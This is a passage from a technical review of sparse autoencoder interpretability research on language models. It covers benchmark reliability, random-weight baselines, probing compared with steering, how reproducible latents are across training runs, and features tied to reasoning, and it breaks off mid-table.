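$$\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\, (v_i \odot v_j)$$

where $v_i$ is a learned vector for latent $i$ and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A pair contributes only when both latents are active, so this part can represent what "surprise" and "birthday" mean together.

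Adding a second network reduced the SAE's reconstruction error by 23%, and by 41% when both networks trained together. But in the first version, 95.5% of the correction came from the linear part, which adds a fixed vector for each active latent, as an SAE decoder does. The linear part therefore cannot represent a meaning that depends on two concepts occurring together, so most of the improvement is better evidence that the dictionary was imperfect than that features are related. The second network also made up about a third of the joint model's parameters.

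The evidence for interactions is more modest because it comes from one latent and a fairly weak statistical result. Claflin trained another SAE on the second network and changed the strength of one of its 7,500 latents, chosen because it responded most clearly to combinations of formal and emotional language. The effect on formal words depended on whether they were also emotional (p = 0.027), while a control latent did not show this pattern. Effects can also depend on context even if the activation doesn't encode interactions. For example, an activation can be a plain sum of "surprise" and "birthday" that a later layer combines into joy.

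### Maps that exist only in the prompt

The arrangement of a model's representations can change as it reads a prompt, while an SAE's dictionary stays fixed. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by moving from neighbour to neighbour on the grid, without describing the grid. After enough words, the model predicted valid next steps. When they averaged the activations for each word and plotted them in two dimensions, the words formed the grid.

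To measure this change, they used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between words that are neighbours on the grid:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Accuracy did not follow the curve expected if the model only needed to have seen a word once or twice before.

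New arrangements can coexist with old ones. When weekdays were placed around a ring in a shuffled order, the two directions of greatest variation still showed the normal weekly circle, and the next two showed the new ring. The model learned to follow the new order.

A fixed dictionary might still reconstruct such activations. Suppose attention adds information about earlier words to each word's activation, with less weight on more distant words. Words close together on the grid tend to follow the same words, so their average activations become similar and the grid appears in these averages. Latents for "apple appeared recently" and "bird appeared recently" could then describe every activation without any latent for the grid. A researcher would see the grid only by comparing the strengths of these latents across many tokens.

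It is unclear how much of the effect comes from such simple traces. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks on two graphs and found both graphs' layouts in the activations at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. They conclude that the model probably both infers the overall structure and copies local transitions.

Lubana and colleagues tested what dictionaries recover when Gemma-2-2B processes 500-word walks on a graph. The codes of standard SAEs showed the graph only partially, while the predictable code showed it clearly. Replacing the final word's predictable code with another word's changed the model's next prediction as the graph implied for four of nine target words. None of the other codes allowed such edits. Because the predictable code also uses a fixed dictionary, having a fixed set of directions does not explain why standard SAEs recover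 the graph only partially. The limit on active latents and the separate treatment of each token are likelier causes.

A model may not be able to freely use a map found in its activations. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced the basic effect in four newer models but found that the models often could not apply the new representations flexibly. A follow-up, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), reports that worked examples in the prompt can help models do this.

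### The same concept in another domain

A latent that represents a general concept should work on kinds of text that the researcher did not use to find it. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this with answerability, which is whether the model has the information it needs to answer a question. They searched SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model for single latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions about short passages. The best latent had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe.

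They then applied the same latents and probe to other kinds of questions. Several latents and the probe did well on equations, which are unanswerable when they contain an undefined variable. A few latents matched the probe on another set of questions about passages. The latents did badly on yes/no questions. Some latents did well on questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, but the probe did badly. Combining several latents helped on the original questions but did not beat the best single latent on the others.

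The SAE had good latents for the yes/no, equation and celebrity questions, but a search on the original passages had selected different ones. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that the SAE split one general feature into several specific ones. Alternatively, the model may have no general feature for answerability and may represent a missing variable differently from an unfamiliar name. The probe's uneven results fit either explanation, so it is unclear whether the SAE caused the poor transfer.

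Results from image models are more favourable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers using SAE codes generally did better on unfamiliar kinds of images than classifiers using the original embeddings. The exception was a ResNet, an older type of image model, trained only on the ImageNet collection.

The SAE's training data also matters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that an SAE trained on broad text spends its limited latents on common patterns. It found that SAEs trained only on medical text had more specific and readable medical latents than Gemma Scope. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tested SAEs on words with several meanings, and found that training on the same kind of data as the test gave higher precision but lower recall than training on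 general web text.

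## How recovery is tested on language models, and how far the tests can be trusted

On artificial data, researchers can compare each latent with the feature it should represent. A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers instead test whether latents can be used to detect a concept that people have labelled, match a written description, or change one of the model's answers without changing others. An SAE that had recovered the model's features should do well on all of these tests. But an SAE can also do well for other reasons, and several of the standard tests are poor at distinguishing those cases from actual recovery.

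### Substitutes for the true features

*SAEBench* combines eight measures and applies them to more than 200 SAEs. One is the absorption rate, in a version that covers every layer. Another, loss recovered, compares the language model's prediction loss when it runs on reconstructions ($H^*$) with its normal loss ($H_{\text{orig}}$) and its loss when the activation is zero ($H_0$):

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

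If the loss is 2.0 with the original activations, 2.3 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with the activations ablated, the score is 0.96, even though the loss has risen by 15%. Good reconstruction at a low L0 also doesn't guarantee meaningful latents. *SAEBench* points out that an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input, and we would learn nothing about the model's features.

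Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. It selects the $k$ latents whose average strength differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a linear probe on them. The test can reveal combination latents, but only if $k$ is small. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for each of four red shapes and none for "red". If the shapes are equally common, the best single latent detects a quarter of the red objects, for an accuracy of 62.5% on a balanced test set. A probe on all four latents can be perfect. Absorption lowers the score much less. A general latent that misses 5% of its cases and has no false positives still has an accuracy of 97.5%.

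Automated description tests a latent by having a language model describe it from texts that activate it, then use the description to predict which other texts will activate it. A "red square" latent can score perfectly because it is easy to describe. A "starts with S" latent that misses "short" can also score very well, because the non-activating texts in the test are sampled at random and will rarely include such exceptions.

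Three other measures test whether an SAE keeps concepts separate:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which profession and gender always go together. Researchers set the latents most related to gender to zero and measure how much better the classifier becomes at identifying professions.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses one probe for each of several classes, such as different professions. Setting the latents for one class to zero should harm that class's probe and leave the others intact.
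- **RAVEL** edits facts. It copies some latent strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris", using a trained mask to choose which ones. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5.

These three measures are relevant to combined features because a latent that merged gender with profession, or country with language, should lower the score. TPP also tests whether sibling features in a hierarchy have separate latents, but not whether the parent feature's latent fires. None of the eight measures directly tests binding or whether a latent keeps its meaning across contexts.

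On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL at typical L0 values, though they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs often had no advantage. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and descriptions generally improved in every design. Absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR got worse for most of the other designs. These declines are consistent with larger dictionaries splitting general latents into specific ones. But the Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents the tested concepts poorly.

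### Testing the tests

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin, who had worked on *SAEBench*, audited five of its original measures and a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. He first ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so that any variation between runs was noise. From that variation he calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be trusted at the 95% level.

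| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

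Chanin then tested SAEs throughout training, when a sensible measure of quality should rise. SCR and TPP both fell over training when he calculated them by removing 500 latents. SCR also fell at its usual setting of 10 latents for both BatchTopK SAEs he trained.

Chanin trained a second set of SAEs to test the comparison researchers usually want to make, which is between variants of one design. These were Matryoshka SAEs with one to four nested levels, trained with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants more clearly than chance. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, which says little about recovery. The other three were RAVEL and the larger version of sparse probing with one latent and with five. On many of the remaining scores, a different variant scored best with each seed. A small gain on such a score is therefore very little evidence of an improvement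 if a paper trains each variant only once.

The last part of the audit used the artificial data of SynthSAEBench, where Chanin could compare scores with true recovery. He built artificial versions of three measures and applied them to 35 SAEs. This table gives the rank correlation between each score and the MCC, which should be close to 1 for a good measure:

| Measure | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
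|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of features (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

SCR with 10 latents ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although it otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. TPP was unrelated to recovery at its usual setting of 10 latents. Sparse probing did best, but its accuracy saturates. With 16 latents, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

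Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. That would remove two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had led, and two of the three that bear on combined features. The third is RAVEL, which the audit could not check against known features because it needs a real language model to edit. The audit also left out absorption, which is meant to diagnose one specific failure, not to measure general quality. The ground-truth results depend on the design of the artificial data. Across versions of that data, the correlation between SCR at its usual setting and the MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. The falling scores during training don't depend on the artificial data, because they came from Gemma-2-2B.

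### SAEs with random parts

Another way to check a test is to give it something that should fail. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, three of four designs had an explained variance of about 0.7 but recovered at most 9% of the known features. For language models, where they could not count recovered features, they trained SAEs with some of the parts fixed at random values:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. The encoder can still learn.
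- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random directions, and only its thresholds and the decoder can learn.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
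|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Automated descriptions of the soft-frozen SAE's latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so high scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

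The conclusion about the scores seems right, but "match" is too strong. No single random version matches the trained SAE in every column. The paper's headline comparison combines a probing score of 0.69 from the frozen decoder with a RAVEL score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Across two language models, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL, according to the paper's own tests. Some of the ties are also weak evidence, because every version on layer 19, including the trained SAEs, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on RAVEL, which is about what an edit that did nothing would get.

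A soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal about the model's features. If a feature's direction $f$ is perpendicular to a latent's starting direction $w_0$, training can move the latent to $0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$ without violating the constraint. The latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the required similarity to $w_0$ to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 with the feature. The soft-frozen SAE's score on RAVEL is therefore weaker evidence against the test than it first appears.

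The frozen encoder is a better control for sparse probing. Its single-latent accuracy of 0.64 is close to the 0.65 that *SAEBench* reports for the best single coordinate of the residual stream. The language model's activations are already organised by concept, so some of the 73,728 random directions will correlate with almost any label. A fair baseline for this test is therefore about 0.65, rather than the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and the trained SAE is only 0.07 above it. With five latents, the gap between trained and random encoders is wider, at 0.12.

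Using a different test, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) did find a difference between trained and random SAEs. An SAE trained with its decoder frozen at random values was significantly worse than a fully trained one at editing what GPT-2 small represents about a sentence. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder also did badly on RAVEL, so the two results are compatible. Both suggest that good decoder directions matter more in tests that change the model's behaviour than in tests that only check when a latent fires.

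### Comparison with a dictionary built from labels

Makelov and colleagues studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had established what the model keeps track of in this task: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which comes first. One can therefore build a dictionary for the task directly from labels. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation on sentences with that answer minus the average over all sentences:

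$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

To change the answer from Mary to Alice, one subtracts $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and adds $u_{\text{Alice}}$. Such edits usually had the same effect on the model's output as inserting the activation from a sentence that contained Alice. They therefore set a demanding standard for SAEs, without assuming that SAE latents match the labelled directions one-to-one.

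In the corresponding SAE edit, the researchers removed one active latent and added another. Ordinary L1 SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs were competitive with it, and so, to a lesser extent, were gated SAEs, another newer design. Both were more competitive when the researchers could pick the best latents for each edit without regard to their labels. These SAEs were trained only on sentences of this type. L1 SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than those trained for the task.

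This is one of the few tests designed with combination latents in mind. Makelov and colleagues point out that an SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one for each combination of the two names and their order. Each sentence would then need only one active latent, and swapping it would always change the answer correctly, but it would also replace everything else the activation represented about the sentence. The researchers therefore measured both whether each edit worked and how much of the reconstruction it removed. An SAE with separate latents can change one name by removing a small part of the reconstruction, whereas an SAE of combinations has to remove all of it. The drawback is that researchers must work out which variables the model uses before they can run the test, so the method best suits simple, repetitive sentences.

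### Linear probes do better with the same labels

If SAEs decompose activations into meaningful concepts, classifiers built on their latents should need fewer training examples and be more robust. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 113 datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. It compares probes trained on up to 128 latents with five ordinary methods that use the original activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

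For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, as someone would in practice, and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Trying many SAEs and reporting only the best test score would have favoured SAEs unfairly. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average test score. Including it also brought no meaningful gain when there were as few as two training examples or when one class made up only 5% of the data. When the researchers gave some of the training examples wrong labels, plain logistic regression did better than an SAE probe.

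Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes under changes of context. They trained probes on eight datasets and then altered the test texts, for instance by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the altered texts. Some of the latents they used were only accidentally related to the concept. For example, when the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, the eight selected latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score on the altered texts by only 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

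Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025. When they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data, SAEs did worse than linear probes. Partly because of this, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a reflection on the 113-dataset study, describes how promising early results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found stronger baselines.

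These results are good evidence against using SAEs for classification when labels are available. They are less informative about whether the latents match the model's features. A probe can use any information in the activation, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and its direction is fitted directly to the labels. An SAE could contain a good latent for harmful intent and still do worse than the probe if the researcher used a small sample to select latents and picked the wrong ones. The results also don't show whether SAEs can find concepts that nobody has thought to label, which is the main reason for training them without labels. Still, if the latents were the concepts the model uses, one would expect the SAE to have at least some advantage with very few examples, and on average it had none.

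### Steering

Steering tests whether the label that describes when a latent activates also describes its effect on the model's output. Researchers strengthen the latent while the model answers a question, and check whether the labelled concept appears in the answer. In the benchmark *AxBench* (2025), a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes it 0. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and far worse than just asking the model to mention the concept.

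Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the test's labels, which came from a language model, were poorly chosen. They instead matched latents to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately, whereas the original test used one strength for all latents. SAE steering then came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA (a method that trains small additions to a model's weights) on several forums, but prompting still did better.

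The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, because the LoRA score comes from the original set of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had found a well-matched latent. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than on the original set, which suggests that they were easier. Their method also needs labelled data, so it lacks an advantage that SAEs have over probes.

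Their results on the labels are more convincing. When the researchers looked only at whether the concept appeared in the answer, the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed. Dropping the step that selected latents by their effect on the output made only a modest difference, so latents chosen because they fired on the right texts usually also had the right effect. This shows that an SAE has some latents whose labels fit both their activity and their effect, but not how common they are. The concepts were forum topics such as baseball, which do not test whether latents represent nested concepts or keep "red" separate from "square".

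### Whether another training run finds the same latents

If latents correspond to features of the language model, SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting values should find the same latents. Estimates of this overlap vary widely. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that Paulo and Belrose found that runs shared only about 30% of their latents. Leask and colleagues found 94% for some SAEs on GPT-2.

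In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different random seeds. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did, but few latents were near that average. Many had a match in almost every other SAE, and a smaller group had a match in almost none.

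Individual unstable latents matter less than stable ones. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To make up for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Automated descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to refer to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of descriptions of stable latents.

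However, the unstable latents' directions occupied a smaller region of activation space than those of the stable latents, and this region was much the same from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often represent the same few dimensions with different sets of directions. They reproduced this with artificial features confined to a few dimensions, where SAEs found the right subspace but not the individual features. Tiling a curve should have the same effect. Instability can therefore be a sign of structure that single directions don't capture.

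Stability does not prove correctness either, because SAEs could make the same mistakes in every run. The sparsity penalty always favours an absorbed "spaniel" latent over a faithful one, and a "red square" latent over separate latents for "red" and "square". Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained new SAEs from that starting point. The new SAEs were more stable and explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones, but the procedure would keep any merged latent that every run had learned.

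Reproducibility also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same best match in the larger run, with similarities of at least 0.7. On Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

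| Training activations | BatchTopK latents recovered | ReLU latents recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction and sparse probing scores were already close to their final values by 50 million activations, and often well before. Two SAEs can therefore score about equally well on the usual tests while sharing fewer than half their latents. This again suggests that the tests are not very sensitive to which latents an SAE has learned.

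The study varied the amount of data but not the random seed, so it does not show how well two SAEs trained on 500 million activations would agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random values. If they did, independent runs could agree less than the table suggests. More data also did not reliably reduce absorption. SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations often had less of it than those trained on 500 million.

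## Whether single features track reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In it, they check intermediate results and replace approaches that fail. Several groups have reported SAE latents for these behaviours. Such latents would help auditors see when a model is uncertain about a step or changes its plan. But reasoning models also use characteristic words at these moments, such as "wait" and "perhaps", so a latent that detects only these words would be hard to distinguish from one that detects the underlying behaviour.

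### Latents that fire near reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from the words. They compared solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that R1 uses unusually often and that suggest reasoning. They then trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model that learned from R1's output. Each latent received a score:

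$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i(\bar{R})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\bar{R})}$$

Here $\mu_i(R)$ is latent $i$'s average activation from two tokens before a reasoning word to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i(\bar{R})$ is its average activation elsewhere. $H_i$ is 1 if the latent responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one.

The researchers inspected the 200 latents with the highest scores and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model with each of these by adding the latent's decoder direction at twice its maximum strength. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, nine latents raised accuracy by at least 0.5 percentage points, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. The nine best, and one that shortened the model's answers, went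 on to a fuller test in which the model answered each question four times and the majority answer counted. These are some of the results:

| Steering | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per AIME problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| Latent 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| Latent 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |
| Latent 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
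| Latent 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

The largest gain, from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME, represents only four more problems solved out of 30, and it was the best result among ten latents. The MATH-500 gains partly reflect selection, since the researchers used the same benchmark to choose nine of the ten. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much of the remaining improvement is chance. Still, latent 61104 slightly shortened the model's reasoning on all three benchmarks, so its gains do not come simply from longer reasoning.

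Galichin and colleagues also tested whether these latents exist before a model learns to reason. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found no close match in it for any of the 46 latents. After they trained the SAE further on the base model's activations for reasoning text, 4% of the latents had one, and after a final stage with the reasoning model, 60% did. They conclude that most of these features emerge only when a model is fine-tuned for reasoning.

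However, a direction can exist in a model without having its own latent in a particular SAE. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computed steering vectors from a base model and a reasoning model for backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Both made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. In this case, fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model uses an existing direction.

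### Using latents to choose how to steer

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used much smaller SAEs, with 5–15 latents. They trained these on the average activation of each sentence in a reasoning trace, so each latent represents a broad category of reasoning step. When they retrained one SAE with five random seeds, an average of 93% of its latents matched between runs.

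They then used the latents to make a base model behave like its reasoning counterpart. At each token, this hybrid works as follows:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activation, and the strongest latent determines the category.
3. The hybrid adds a vector for that category to the base model's activation, and the base model predicts again.

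The researchers trained these vectors, together with a small network that sets their strength, to make the base model produce the reasoning model's next token where the two models' predictions differ. They did not use the SAE's decoder directions as the vectors.

The score is how much of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model the hybrid closes. On MATH-500, for example, the base model for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%, so the hybrid closed 60% of the gap. The average was 76% for four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and about 8% for four models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The paper gives the second average as 11%, which matches its results only if QwQ-32B, which learned in both ways, is included. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement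 learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, steering with a random category reduced the average recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so the latents carry useful information about which kind of step comes next. But they could do so by detecting typical wording. The hybrid also needs the reasoning model to determine where to steer and the trained vectors to produce the effect.

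Successful steering also does not show that an SAE was needed to find the direction. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) changed how much models backtrack with vectors computed without an SAE. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* proposes both an SAE-based method and one that computes directions directly from the activations. Other work makes stronger claims about SAE latents. Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* reports backtracking latents in SAEs trained on DeepSeek-R1, and *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) treats each decoder direction as a "reasoning vector" for one basic behaviour.

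### Suppressing the most active latents

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without its chain of thought. They turned reasoning off by leaving the section for it empty, so the model wrote only its solution. They trained a separate TopK SAE for each mode and ranked latents by their total activation over all tokens. The top latent in thinking mode, 4416, fired during calculations and on phrases such as "let's see". The top latent in the other mode fired mostly on mathematical formatting.

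The researchers then suppressed each of the three most active thinking latents while the model wrote its chain of thought:

| Change after suppression | Latent 28634 | Latent 4416 | Latent 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "wait" and "let me", per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| Formulas, per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Answers still in the required box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
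| Output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Share of distinct words | −63% | −37% | −42% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting share representations, and that thinking mode depends on fragile coordination among a few latents. The interventions clearly damage the output, but selecting latents by total activation favours those that are strong almost everywhere, whatever they represent. Removing so much activation could disrupt any task. A better test would also suppress equally active latents with no apparent connection to reasoning. The fall in the proportion of distinct words is also hard to interpret, because this proportion drops as any text gets longer and common words recur.

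### Why sparsity may favour a cue word

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a theoretical reason to expect latents for words such as "wait". They suppose that reasoning traces share a cue word but otherwise vary widely, and model the activation as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The unit vector $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $g$ represents everything that varies between traces. It is spread evenly over $k - 1$ other directions and has an average squared length of 1, and $b$ sets its scale. The dictionary is perfect, with one latent for each of the $k$ perpendicular directions. (In this model, $k$ is the number of directions, not the number of active latents.)

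An L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ reduces the size of every strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue loses little, because all its strength is in one latent. The varied part is divided among $k - 1$ latents with a typical strength of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ each, so most of them fall below the cut-off if there are enough directions. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected sum of their squared strengths is at most $b^2\,\Psi(u)$, where

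$$\Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, suppose the cue and the varied part are equally strong ($a = b$) and $\lambda/b = 0.5$. The table shows the share of the original squared strength that remains in the code. The exact values come from a formula in the proof.

| Dimensions of the varied part | $u$ | Varied part, upper bound | Varied part, exact | Cue |
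|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.56 |

Unlike absorption, this effect does not require one feature to be nested in another. A similar but weaker theorem covers TopK SAEs. With 1,000 varied dimensions and 20 active latents, the SAE can keep at most 34% of the varied part. With 100 dimensions and eight or more active latents, the bound is above 100%, so it sets no limit.

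The theorem shows that an SAE keeps what is concentrated in one direction and loses what is spread evenly over many. The mathematics does not require $v_1$ to represent a word. If a language model had a single direction for "this step is wrong", active however the doubt was worded, that direction could be $v_1$ and the SAE would keep it. The theorem also relies on the assumption that the varied part contains no recurring components that a dictionary could learn. It therefore describes what happens if reasoning has no stable directions of its own, and whether it has any is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments.

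### Inserting words into ordinary text

In these experiments, a latent counts as a genuine reasoning latent only if it fires much more on reasoning than on other text, does not fire on typical reasoning phrases when no reasoning is present, and keeps firing on paraphrases of the reasoning.

Ma and colleagues first looked for latents that meet the first criterion. They took excerpts of up to 64 tokens from two collections of reasoning traces, one on mathematics and one on general questions, and from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. For each latent, they recorded the maximum strength in each excerpt and calculated the effect size

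$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning text} - \text{mean on other text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

For example, if the means are 6 and 2 and the standard deviation is 5, $d$ is 0.8, which by convention is a large effect. In each configuration (a model, a layer and a reasoning collection), the 100 latents with the highest $d$ became candidates. Several earlier studies had chosen reasoning latents in a similar way. Ma and colleagues note that other studies, including a 2026 steering study by Fang and colleagues, start from reasoning words. Fang and colleagues' method selects latents that raise the model's scores for such words.

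The next test was to insert a few of the tokens that most activated a candidate into the web text. The researchers tried single tokens, pairs and triplets, and tokens with the words that usually precede them. They classified each latent by the largest effect that any of these insertions produced. The table shows five of the 22 configurations:

| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Large effect | Medium | Small | Negligible |
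|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | Mathematics | 58 | 13 | 19 | 10 |
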